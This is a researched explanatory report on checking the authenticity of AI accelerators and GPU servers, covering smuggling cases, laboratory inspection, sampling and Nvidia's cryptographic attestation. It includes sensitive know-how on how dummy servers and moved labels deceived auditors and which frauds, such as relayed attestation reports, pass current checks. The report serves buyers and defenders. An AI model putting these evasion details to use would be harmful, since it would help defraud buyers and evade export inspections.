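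- AS6081 is for independent distributors, which have no contract with the manufacturer. They have to disclose what they know of a part's history and test a sample of each batch. The tests begin with the paperwork and a microscope, and go on to solvents that reveal false markings, X-rays, and opening some parts to examine the die.

These standards were written for ordinary components. Opening three $2 chips from a batch costs $6 plus the laboratory's time, but opening three accelerators could destroy $67,500 of hardware at the Lenovo price of $22,500 each. The rules on records and returns apply much better to accelerators.

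### What a grey-market buyer gives up

A genuine, new accelerator from outside the authorised channel may still be worth less than the same model from an authorised seller, because many warranties cover only the first buyer or only goods from an approved seller. If one of eight GPUs in a server fails and the owner can't get a replacement, they may lose the use of more than an eighth of the machine, because many programs divide their work among all eight.

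Firmware updates can also be hard to get. Anyone can download Nvidia's standard data-centre drivers, but firmware for the shared baseboards usually comes through the server maker, which may ask for a serial number and a support contract. Independent workshops can replace broken parts but can't sign new firmware. Nvidia says it doesn't support restricted products, but this policy concerns hardware that US law keeps from certain buyers. It doesn't imply that Nvidia would refuse to help someone who lawfully bought a used H100 in Texas. Such a buyer should ask the server maker about access to updates before paying.

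The buyer may not own the chip. In most legal systems a thief can't pass on ownership, so the true owner can reclaim stolen goods from someone who bought them in good faith. A seller who broke a promise to Nvidia not to resell may still pass on ownership, but the buyer then has a machine listed in Nvidia's records under another company's name. Governments can also seize smuggled goods before they arrive, and a buyer who has already paid must then recover the money from the smuggler.

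### Forged papers, returned goods and insiders

Invoices are the weakest of these records. The sellers of the hollow RTX 5090s in Germany had plausible ones, and a buyer can detect a good forgery only by calling the company named on it. When a shop resells a return whose contents were swapped, the shop and the invoice are both real, so the shop has to catch the swap. A distributor that checks returns as AS6496 requires should catch most of them, but a shop that only weighs the box will miss a hollow card if the thief has added weight.

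Insiders are harder to guard against because they can make the manufacturer's own records false. Keelung prosecutors allege that this happened with 130 B300 servers, but no court has ruled on the charges.

According to Focus Taiwan, prosecutors say a Taiwanese server seller, Flying Tiger Technology, got onto Nvidia's whitelist by undisclosed means and ordered 130 servers for a data centre run by Chief Telecom. The defendants allegedly knew that Chief Telecom had too little electricity and bandwidth for that many servers. They allegedly had Chang, a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, ask Nvidia to approve the order on the false claim that the required verification was complete. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) adds that some defendants allegedly created fake websites, and that prosecutors called Chang the "key figure" in releasing the GPUs.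 Of the 130 servers, 74 reached buyers in China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and customs officers stopped the other 56. Prosecutors put the illicit proceeds at more than $21.2 million, or about $286,000 for each server delivered, and the man they say received the money is still at large.

Breaking the US export limits is not itself a crime in Taiwan, as The Korea Times (2026) notes, so prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery. They charged a ninth over money allegedly taken from a distributor. The Next Web (2026) calls the prosecution the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling, and notes that nobody has accused Nvidia itself of wrongdoing. Super Micro told the Associated Press that its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees.

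If the allegations are true, the site-visit rule was sound, because an honest visitor who asked about the power supply would have found the problem. But people who stood to profit from the sale could report that the checks were complete. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by assigning the checks to staff who earn nothing from the sale.

The case also shows the limits of a serial number check. Stan (2026) points out in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* that prosecutors do not allege that any hardware was counterfeit. A Chinese buyer who compared the serial numbers on the invoice, box and board and in the firmware would presumably have found that they matched. Nvidia could have confirmed that it had approved the sale of those servers to a whitelisted company in Taiwan. Only the claims about where the servers were and who could lawfully sell them would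 have been false.

A shareholder lawsuit in California contains a more troubling claim, though the evidence for it is thin. The shareholders allege that Super Micro and some of its executives misled investors about sales to China. Their lawyers filed an amended complaint on 9 October 2026, according to BLB&G's *City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System v. Super Micro Computer, Inc*. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive's wife knew* reports that the complaint quotes a former employee on why the chief growth officer left. She had allegedly emailed requests for Nvidia to release chips with serial numbers associated with GPUs that smugglers had diverted to China, and was made to leave because of it. Tom's Hardware connects this to the criminal case over dummy servers, in which Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg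 Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026).

If a manufacturer ever put the same serial number on two chips, no one could tell them apart from its records, and a buyer who checked either would get the same reassuring answer. But the former employee was describing what was "widely known" in the company and may not have seen it firsthand, and the quotation doesn't show that Nvidia agreed to such a request. Super Micro says that the executive left voluntarily, did not manage its relationship with Nvidia, and did not decide how Nvidia GPUs were distributed to customers.

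Most authorised sellers have a strong reason to be honest, because they would lose access to scarce goods if the manufacturer dropped them. That fear gives buyers some protection but not a guarantee. One of the men charged over the Thai order allegedly wrote that the GPUs were "like gold" and that he couldn't risk losing his partnership. He also asked for a written assurance that nothing illegal was going on.

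### When the authorised channel is slow or closed

Small buyers rarely get priority when a manufacturer or server maker allocates scarce chips. They may avoid the site visit that Nvidia and Super Micro require for orders of more than eight servers, but they can still wait months for delivery. Buyers in countries under US export controls may have no authorised seller.

Whether a buyer should wait for an authorised distributor depends on what the delay costs. In a hypothetical example, a distributor offers an eight-GPU server for $300,000 with a four-month wait, and a broker has one today for $330,000. If each GPU earns $2 an hour after running costs, four months of work are worth about $46,000, so the broker's server appears to be the better deal by $16,000. But a 5% chance that the broker's server is worthless would cancel that advantage, and the lack of a warranty would make the deal worse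 still. The buyer could also rent GPUs during the wait, which avoids the broker but requires trusting a cloud provider.

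## Physical inspection and laboratory testing

Genuine paperwork can accompany the wrong goods, so a careful buyer also inspects them. Switching the card on would have exposed most of the frauds described so far. Laboratory tests can find subtler frauds, but some tests destroy the chip, so a buyer can use those only on a sample.

### Methods, from the cheapest to the most expensive

SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) sets out how laboratories should test for counterfeit electronic parts. It applies once a buyer has decided to use a part that nobody can trace to its maker, and excludes traceable parts from an authorised supplier. According to ERAI, the main document has 11 accompanying method sheets, each sold separately. ACT's *AS6171 Comparison to AS6081* (2017), a sales paper from a New York test laboratory, describes five risk levels, each with its own sequence of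 tests.

Laboratories usually quote for each job rather than publish prices. The table therefore ranks the methods roughly by the labour and equipment they need.

| Method | What it can detect | Effect on the part |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging and labels | Missing units, reopened boxes, serial numbers that don't match | None |
| Board layout and die markings | A lesser board or die, missing chips, new markings on an old die | None, unless the inspector has to remove the heat sink |
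| Powering on | A dead or missing die, a lesser model, missing memory | None |
| Microscopy | Sanding, new engraving, resoldered joints | None from looking, but solvents and scraping do damage |
| X-ray imaging | A die of the wrong size, missing memory stacks, poor solder joints | Normally none |
| Opening the package and imaging the die | A die of the wrong design | Usually destroys it |

An inspector starts by counting the boxes, weighing some of them, and looking for resealed tape and reused antistatic bags. This takes a few minutes per unit and catches careless thieves, but it reveals little about the contents of an undamaged box.

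To check the board, the inspector needs a genuine unit of the same model and revision to compare it with. Photographs are a poor substitute because manufacturers sometimes change components without changing the product's name. The two units should match in layout, part numbers, typefaces and the position of small marks. SAE International's *AS6171/2* (2016) covers this kind of inspection, but only for individual components and multi-chip modules, so a laboratory has to add its own criteria for anything else. An accelerator package, with its die and memory side by side, probably counts as a multi-chip module, but the board around it doesn't.

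Looking at a data-centre accelerator's die is often harder than switching the accelerator on. The inspector has to remove the heat sink, which disturbs the thermal material underneath and may void the warranty.

SAE International's *AS6171/7* (2022) leaves the buyer and the laboratory to agree on how much electrical testing to do, based on the risk. For ordinary chips, the minimum is to measure basic electrical properties at 25°C and compare them with the maker's specification. An accelerator package has thousands of contacts, and Nvidia doesn't publish a full specification of them, so an outside laboratory can't easily test one this way. Instead, it has to run the accelerator in a server known to work. The laboratory, not the seller, should supply the server, operating system and drivers.

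ACT recommends electrical testing as the best way to find salvaged dies and factory rejects, which may carry the maker's genuine markings. This is reasonable for rejects but seems too optimistic for salvaged dies, because many of the suspected counterfeits in ERAI's records had passed an electrical test.

A microscope can show whether someone has sanded off an old part number and engraved a new one. Cheaper chips have black plastic bodies, and forgers often hide the sanding under a fresh black coating. To detect the coating, laboratories wipe the part gently with acetone, then rub harder, then try stronger solvents, one of which they heat to 105°C for up to 45 minutes. They may also scrape the surface with a blade, because some clear coatings resist every solvent. Few buyers would run these tests on an accelerator, and they would learn little if they did, because the part number on a GPU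 die is engraved in bare silicon. X-ray fluorescence is more useful because it identifies the elements in a surface without damaging it. If the maker uses lead-free solder and the test detects lead, someone has probably resoldered the part.

X-ray imaging shows the inside of a package without opening it. Under SAE International's *AS6171/5* (2022), the laboratory compares the image with one of a known genuine part or, if it has none, compares the parts in the shipment with one another. The second method fails if all the parts are fake in the same way. A genuine 80 GB H100 has room for six memory stacks but uses only five, so a laboratory without one for comparison might mistake the unused position for a sign of fraud. X-rays are most useful when a unit fails or when someone suspects an extra component on the board, since a buyer can check the model and memory size more cheaply by switching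 the unit on.

The most expensive method is to open the package and photograph the die. The laboratory can then compare the circuit's overall layout, which is very hard to fake, with that of a genuine die. Laboratories do this on "sacrificial samples" from a batch, according to the trade glossary RF Essentials. A gentler alternative uses infrared light, to which silicon is partly transparent. In *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) used a modified digital camera to photograph circuits through the back of chips still on their boards. The images don't show individual transistors, but they show large blocks of circuitry, which is enough to distinguish one chip design from another.

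SAE International warns that "no amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic" without an unbroken chain of custody back to the maker. A test can prove that a part is wrong, but a pass means only that the laboratory didn't find the kinds of fault it looked for. Accelerators that support attestation are a partial exception.

### How many units to test

A buyer can run destructive or slow tests only on a sample. If a fraction f of a large shipment is bad, the probability that n randomly chosen units are all good, and the tests therefore miss the fraud, is (1 − f)^n. To catch the fraud with 95% confidence, the buyer needs the smallest n that brings this probability to 5% or below. If 5% of the units are bad, the buyer needs 59 tests, which leave a 4.8% chance of missing the fraud, while 58 tests leave a 5.1% chance.

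The last column of this table shows how much hardware the buyer would lose if the test destroyed each accelerator, at $22,500 each.

| Share of bad units | Tests for 95% confidence | Value of the tested hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $652,500 |
| 5% | 59 | $1,327,500 |
| 1% | 299 | $6,727,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $67,387,500 |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad unit, a buyer needs to test about 3/f randomly chosen units, where f is the share of bad units in the shipment. The number hardly depends on shipment size. If 5% of units are bad, 59 tests are enough for a shipment of 5,000 or 50,000. A small shipment needs slightly fewer, because each good unit set aside after testing raises the share of bad units among the rest. If 10 units out of 200 are bad, 51 tests are enough.

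A buyer can easily read too much into a clean result. A shipment with 1% bad units will pass a test of 59 units about 55% of the time. The formula assumes the test always recognises a bad unit. If it recognises only half of them, the buyer needs to test 119 units instead of 59 to catch a shipment with 5% bad units.

Another mistake is to treat tests as independent when they aren't. If a seller has cheated on whole servers, and 5% of the servers are bad, a buyer who tests all 64 GPUs in eight randomly chosen servers has made only eight independent checks and will miss the fraud 66% of the time. Testing one GPU in each of 59 randomly chosen servers would be better.

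The sample must also be random, and the buyer must choose it. A seller who picks the sample can pick good units, and then the buyer learns nothing about the others, even from 1,000 successful tests. The nickel sellers tried something similar when they offered Trafigura two cargoes for inspection. Taking the nearest boxes has much the same problem, since the seller can guess which ones those will be. Instead, the buyer can ask for a full list of serial numbers, wait until all the goods are in one place, and use a random number generator to choose from the list. The inspector should then open those boxes immediately, before anyone can swap the contents.

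Buyers don't need to sample when a test is cheap and harmless enough to run on every unit. They will install and switch on every server anyway, and a short program can record the model, memory size and serial number of every GPU in a cluster. If one GPU in a shipment of 10,000 is hollow, a random sample of 59 has a 99.4% chance of missing it, but a power-on check of every unit will find it. Buyers therefore need sampling mainly for opening boxes before shipment, removing heat sinks, and laboratory work.

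### The inspector's role

Many buyers don't see the goods before delivery, so they hire an inspection company to examine them at the seller's warehouse. The buyer should choose the inspector and pay the fee, because an inspector paid by the seller has a reason to keep the seller happy, especially if the seller provides regular work. If the seller objects to the buyer's choice, the two can appoint an inspector jointly and agree on a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

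The buyer can ask whether a laboratory is accredited for each specific test. AS6171 requires accreditation under ISO 17025, an international standard for technical competence. ACT claimed in 2017 that the vast majority of laboratories lacked this accreditation, but it may have exaggerated because it was advertising its own. PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for accrediting laboratories, requires one accredited laboratory to be the customer's only point of contact, so the customer knows whom to hold responsible for the report.

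A good inspection certificate lists the serial numbers of the units examined and gives the date, place, methods and results. It is evidence only about those units at that time, so it doesn't cover boxes the inspector didn't open or guarantee that the same goods will reach the buyer. If the certificate mentions only the number of boxes and their apparent condition, the buyer should assume that nobody switched anything on. The buyer should also confirm the certificate with the company named as its issuer, as airlines should have done with Safran for AOG's certificates.

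The seller can still swap the goods after the inspector leaves. To guard against this, the inspector can close each crate with a numbered seal and send the numbers directly to the buyer, who compares them with the seals on delivery. SAE International recommends carriers with documented procedures against tampering and substitution. Having the buyer hire the carrier, and having the carrier collect the goods while the inspector is still there, is also safer. Inspecting the goods at the buyer's site after delivery is safest, but the seller will then want some assurance of being paid if the goods pass.

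### The Super Micro dummy servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors described an unusually elaborate attempt to deceive inspectors of AI servers. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer". *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, is the fullest official account and stresses that the charges are only accusations. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but no court has ruled on the charges against the other two.

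Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the required US licence. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, which would be more than 8,000 machines at roughly $300,000 each. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the indictment lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 among the restricted chips.

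Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped Company-1's executives control access during audits, and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

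By then the real servers were in China. Prosecutors say that, to deceive auditors, the group set up thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers, where Company-1 claimed to keep the real ones. Some were in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Law in Action's *For the Love of Motherland* quotes a Wall Street Journal article on the preparations, during which Liaw and others allegedly discussed bringing in 100 people, including forklift operators, and providing meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus. Liaw's team allegedly took photographs of the dummies to send to one of the compliance auditors, who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

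The US Department of Commerce planned its own inspection for December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, and stuck these onto the dummies and their boxes. They then repacked the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed them. AsiaOne adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

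Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. He did so under a deal with prosecutors, and a judge is due to sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The delay came after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The lawyer said that the company's response might include documents relevant to the defence. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

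The inspectors in this case were checking where the servers were, not whether a buyer had received the right ones. Nobody has alleged that the customers in China received fake servers. A dummy poses little risk to a buyer who takes delivery and plugs it in, because it won't start. But it could fool people who pay for servers kept in someone else's building, if they only look at it. These include lenders, investors in machines that another company operates, and buyers who pay after visiting the seller's warehouse.

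Physical inspection can protect against fraud at low cost. The inspector should switch on a random sample of servers and compare the serial numbers in their firmware with those on their labels. A genuine label proves very little by itself, because someone can loosen it with a hair dryer and move it to another machine. The inspector must also be present, because photographs from the party under inspection are no more reliable than that party's word. Even an auditor who is present is unreliable if they accept entertainment from that party. Short notice would make large-scale fraud harder, because assembling a hundred people and many forklifts takes time.

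### Wear and altered circuits

No inspection can establish how long a particular chip will last. SAE International did not design AS6171 to assess reliability, or damage from mishandling and poor storage. An inspector can look for worn connectors, dust and discoloured boards, but a seller can remove many of these signs by cleaning or replacing parts. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs record how many faulty rows of memory they have replaced with spare ones, and nvidia-smi can display the number. A high count is a good reason to reject a used GPU, but a count of zero doesn't mean the GPU is nearly new. A laboratory can cut through the solder joints to look for cracks, though this destroys the unit and reveals little about the condition of the others.

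Small malicious changes to a circuit are also very hard to find. Someone with access to the design or the factory could add a few logic gates that leak a secret or disable the chip when a certain signal arrives. Ordinary tests would probably never produce that signal, so the chip would pass them. SAE International notes that the AS6171 tests may happen to detect tampering but weren't designed to. The most direct way to check for such changes is to expose the circuit, photograph it with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the design files.

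*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports what is probably the most informative public trial of this method. The trial used four chips from different manufacturing generations, the oldest at 90 nanometres and the newest at 28. One team made small changes to the design files, and the other team compared the files with the real chips to find the differences. It found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which has the smallest features. The search also produced about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million logic cells (small standard groups of transistors), or roughly one in 3,000.

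This result is encouraging for older chips, but an accelerator is much harder to check. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and is made on a process several generations newer than 28 nanometres. Even if it had only 3 billion logic cells, the same error rate would produce a million false alarms. The buyer would also need Nvidia's design files, which are among its most valuable secrets. And since the method destroys the chip, it can show only that the destroyed chip was clean. If an attacker had altered a single chip for one customer, a sample of 59 would almost certainly miss it.

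Better X-ray methods may eventually remove some of these obstacles. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas et al., 2024) describes imaging the inside of a commercial chip at a resolution of about 4 nanometres. That is fine enough for modern circuits, but the method required a particle accelerator as the source of X-rays, and the sample was a fragment only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. Even a perfect image would reveal only where a chip differs from its design files. It would not expose a hidden function that the designer had included from the start, which some governments fear in foreign chips.

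## Cryptographic proof of a chip's identity

In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the buyer of two second-hand H100 cards with an unexpected device code asked whether they were counterfeit or refurbished. One person replied, and could speak only about Nvidia's cryptographic check, which would show "to a degree of certainty" that each card had a real H100 die. The check couldn't explain the code or the warranty stickers, or rule out that the die came from another board.

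The check also requires equipment that the buyer of two cards may not own. He would have to put the GPU into its confidential-computing mode, which encrypts data passing between the GPU and the server's main processor (CPU). This mode works only if the CPU has a matching one, Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. He would then have to install a hypervisor and a virtual machine before he could run the test.

### Signatures and certificates

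A public-key signature depends on two large numbers, a private key and a public key, that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. Changing a single character of the message makes the signature invalid. To know whose public key it is, a buyer needs a certificate, which is a statement such as "this key belongs to an H100 that we made", signed with the manufacturer's own key. Manufacturers usually certify chips in stages. A root key certifies other keys, which certify individual chips, so the manufacturer can keep the root key locked away.

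### Nvidia's check, step by step

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but has published only part of the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of the rest from messages intercepted between Nvidia's software and an H100. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same keys and certificate check. The process has five steps.

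1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret into fuses in the die. This is the private half of the chip's device identity key. It is different for every chip, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia signs a certificate for the public half.
2. Each time the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware before running it. It also computes hashes of the firmware (a hash is a short number that changes if any part of a file changes) and mixes them with the fused secret to produce another pair of keys, the attestation key. The GPU signs the public half with its device identity key.
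3. The buyer runs a program called a verifier, which collects five certificates. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU, and the provisioner, model and root certificates come from Nvidia's driver. The key in each certificate signs the one before it in this list. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has altered the driver, and asks Nvidia's servers whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others.
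4. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a fresh random number. The GPU returns a report that contains the nonce and 64 records, including hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of correct hashes for those versions of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.

The verifier then reports its results, which include the status of each certificate, whether the nonce and hashes matched, the hardware model, the firmware version, and a number unique to the chip. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* gives the full list.

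| What the seller or provider does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Marks an RTX 3090 die as an H100 | Fails at step 3, because Nvidia never certified that die as an H100 |
| Sells a real H100 as an H200 | Every signature is valid, so the buyer has to notice the model name in the results |
| Plays back a recorded answer from a real H100 | Fails at step 4, because the recording contains an old nonce |
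| Alters the GPU's firmware | The GPU should refuse to run it at step 2, and if it ran anyway, the hashes would not match at step 5 |
| Moves a real SXM die to a PCIe card | Passes, if the card works |
| Alters the part of Nvidia's driver that runs on the CPU | Passes |

The last row surprised a developer who loaded a modified driver and found that the check still succeeded. The reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains that the hashes cover the card's own firmware, its fuses, and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself. A tenant can check the driver only through a separate report from the CPU about the software in the virtual machine.

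A genuine GPU can also fail attestation. On some Hopper GPUs, diagnostic tests permanently turn off faulty memory channels by burning more fuses, which changes the hashes. According to Nvidia, this can make attestation fail with driver versions r550.0 to r550.90.12 and is not a security flaw. A buyer should therefore repeat a failed check with a newer driver before accusing the seller. If the GPU fails only with the old driver, it has probably had a memory fault, and anyone selling it as new should have to explain the fault.

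### Which products support it

Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that the process for a single GPU is the same on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. Some workstation and server cards also support attestation. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a server with eight RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell cards in confidential mode. This set-up excludes partitioned and virtual GPUs, so a tenant who rents part of a card could not use it. Owners also need the right firmware and driver versions, which Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists for each GPU.

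*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that consumer cards don't support the check. These include the RTX 4090 and 5090, the cards forgers are known to fake most often.

The check normally needs an internet connection. Nvidia runs a remote service that examines the GPU's evidence and returns a signed result. A buyer can run the verifier locally instead, but it still depends on Nvidia's servers. Intel's attestation service includes a local verifier, which Intel says gets the reference hashes and certificate status from Nvidia. A computer with no connection could check the signatures and nonce using saved files, but it could not tell whether Nvidia had since revoked a certificate. Each online check also gives Nvidia the user's IP address and the chip's identity, which the owner of a smuggled chip may want to hide.

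Nvidia's check relies on AMD and Intel CPUs that can sign reports about themselves and the virtual machines they run. The two companies seem to offer less for their own GPUs. Akash Network's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution*, last updated in October 2025, lists no support for confidential computing on either company's GPUs.

Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes reports from AMD's security processor, Intel's TDX module, and a virtual security chip that Google manages. These reports help a tenant check the virtual machine. Google does not appear to offer customers a comparable report signed by a TPU, so customers still have to trust what Google tells them about a TPU's identity.

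### Use by rental networks

Akash is an open marketplace where companies and individuals rent out computing capacity, so it can't assume that a listed GPU exists. It has relied on human auditors to check the hardware. According to its proposal AEP-29, manual checks become difficult as the number of providers grows. Checks also become more important once the network pays incentives automatically, because no one is there to stop a payment for falsely listed hardware.

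AEP-29 describes an automatic alternative. The provider's machine collects evidence from its CPU and GPU, a verifier compares the evidence with the makers' reference values, and a policy determines whether the machine is accepted. The planned work covers only setting up a suitable server, confirming by hand that attestation works, and documenting the settings for providers. Providers need an H100 or H200 and a recent Intel or AMD server CPU. Consumer cards don't qualify, so Akash would still need auditors or some other test for them.

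Where a network supports attestation, a tenant can run the check inside the rented virtual machine with Nvidia's free software. It takes about half a minute and doesn't interrupt other work. Tenants should repeat it after a reboot, an update or a move to another server, because an old report doesn't apply to a new GPU. Confidential mode may be listed as "off" for GPUs that communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. This isn't necessarily a fault, because these GPUs can use another protected mode that covers the whole group.

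An on-screen "verified" message is weak evidence if the provider supplied the virtual machine, because the provider could have altered the program that prints it. The tenant should instead generate the nonce and check the signed report on a computer they control.

### What a valid report leaves open

Nvidia describes attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and running authentic firmware. That description is fair, but buyers and tenants usually want to know more.

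- Location: the results have no field for it, so a GPU in Frankfurt and one in Singapore produce the same kind of report.
- Exclusive use: confidential mode is meant to stop the host from reading a tenant's data on the GPU. However, Gu and colleagues note that a hostile host may detach the GPU and assign it to another virtual machine. The report doesn't show who will be using the GPU an hour later.
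- Speed: a genuine GPU may be slow because the provider has limited its power or cooled it badly. Confidential computing doesn't guarantee that the GPU will be available at all.
- Wear: the results don't include hours of use or past temperatures.
- Ownership: the certificate belongs to the chip, so a stolen chip will pass unless Nvidia has revoked its certificate.
- The work itself: the GPU that signed the report may not be the one running the tenant's program.

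### The relay problem

Suppose a provider advertises 100 H100s but owns one, along with 99 cheaper GPUs. Whenever a tenant sends a nonce, the provider forwards it to the real H100 and returns that chip's report. The report is new, the signatures are valid, and the nonce matches. Nonces prevent a provider from reusing old reports but not from getting new ones from another machine.

A tenant who rents many GPUs has a partial defence, because every report contains the chip's unique number. A tenant with 64 GPUs should see 64 different numbers. This check won't help 100 tenants who rent one GPU each, unless they compare their reports.

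A better defence is to attest the CPU as well and encrypt all work sent to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a process in which the CPU signs a report on the software in the virtual machine, the GPU signs its own report, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the checks succeed. A cheaper GPU without those keys couldn't read the data it received. The provider could forward the encrypted data to the real H100, but then the H100 would do the work.

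This defence depends on both reports, since an altered driver could reveal the keys. Intel's attestation service can check the two reports together. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Yeluri, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), from a group that includes engineers at Intel, Nvidia and Microsoft, proposes a standard format for the combined result. Support for multi-GPU machines has also improved. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could attach only one to a confidential virtual machine, whereas the Blackwell paper describes encrypted links between several GPUs.

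Even the combined result doesn't show where the server is or who can open it. Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated some trusted-hardware systems, so a tenant who receives a valid report still has to trust whoever controls the building. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain and runs several services on such machines, reports in *Mind the Gap* that CPU makers respond that they do not design these products to resist an attacker with physical access. This is reasonable if the server belongs to a large cloud company with guards and a reputation to protect, but it offers little reassurance to someone who rents from a stranger on an open network.

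### Data Center Execution Assurance

A dishonest operator might claim that a server is in a well-known company's data centre when it is in the operator's own building. To support the claim, the operator could rent one server in the real data centre and forward any questions about the platform to it. The customer would then receive genuine evidence about two machines and think it was all about the same machine.

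*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It links the CPU's report to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software a server loads as it starts and signs the record on request. The cloud provider that owns the data centre issues a certificate for each TPM in it.

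In the stronger version of DCEA, an Intel feature measures the hypervisor and a virtual TPM as the server starts. The virtual TPM is a software version of the TPM chip, and it serves the virtual machine. It creates a signing key that works only while the measurements have their expected values, and the physical TPM signs a statement about that key. The virtual machine then puts a hash of the public key into the report it gets from the Intel CPU.

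The customer sends a nonce and receives a report from the CPU and another from the TPM, both of which must contain the nonce. The CPU report's certificate chain must lead to Intel and the TPM report's to the cloud provider, and the CPU's report must name the key that signed the TPM's. The measurements that appear in both reports must also match. If the operator forwards the TPM requests to another server, the keys or measurements should fail to match. Two servers running the same software produce the same measurements, so the design relies on the TPM's certificate and a hardware number in the CPU's report to identify the machine.

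DCEA is designed for cases where the operator may control the operating system, the hypervisor and all network traffic. It assumes that the cloud provider doesn't tamper with its hardware and certifies only TPMs in its own data centres. It also assumes that the CPU and TPM makers' keys are safe and that the hardware has no unknown flaws. Under these assumptions, Rezabek and colleagues prove mathematically that an accepted pair of reports comes from one physical machine. They also examine six kinds of software attack, including the relay, and argue that defeating the relay defeats the other five because an attacker would need those five to carry out the relay.

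The guarantee is weaker for an ordinary rented virtual machine, because the cloud provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, and the customer depends on it to run them honestly. DCEA is most useful to someone who trusts a large cloud company but not the middleman who rents its servers. It does little for a tenant who distrusts the cloud provider, which is the more common worry when renting GPUs from an unfamiliar company.

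Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud and ran each operation 500 times. The virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to answer, the CPU's report took 0.05 seconds, and the comparison took 0.2 seconds, so they estimate a total of roughly 0.6 seconds. The physical TPM took 0.55 seconds, and the CPU's report took 1.1 seconds on a local server. These slower figures would bring the total to nearly two seconds, which is still negligible for a rental that lasts hours. Availability is a bigger obstacle, because Google Cloud was the only one of the five providers they compared that supported both versions. The prototype covers only the CPU and its virtual machine, so a tenant would still need the encrypted session described above to connect the GPU to them.

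Google already offers a simpler check. Each Intel CPU's report includes a number that identifies the host machine, and Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to look it up in a public registry of Google's hosts. The registry gives the host's zone and the date Google last renewed its attestation certificates. Google also ties the report to the customer's project, zone and virtual machine, so that nobody can substitute another machine's report. Flashbots has added the registry check to its own software, though it would prefer a method that any provider could adopt.

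Intel has proposed such a method, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a provider signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. When Flashbots described the proposal, it knew of no concrete deployment date. Unlike DCEA, neither method shows whether the hypervisor is intact, and both depend on the provider's word about where its machines are. Measuring network delays from known places is another way to test location.

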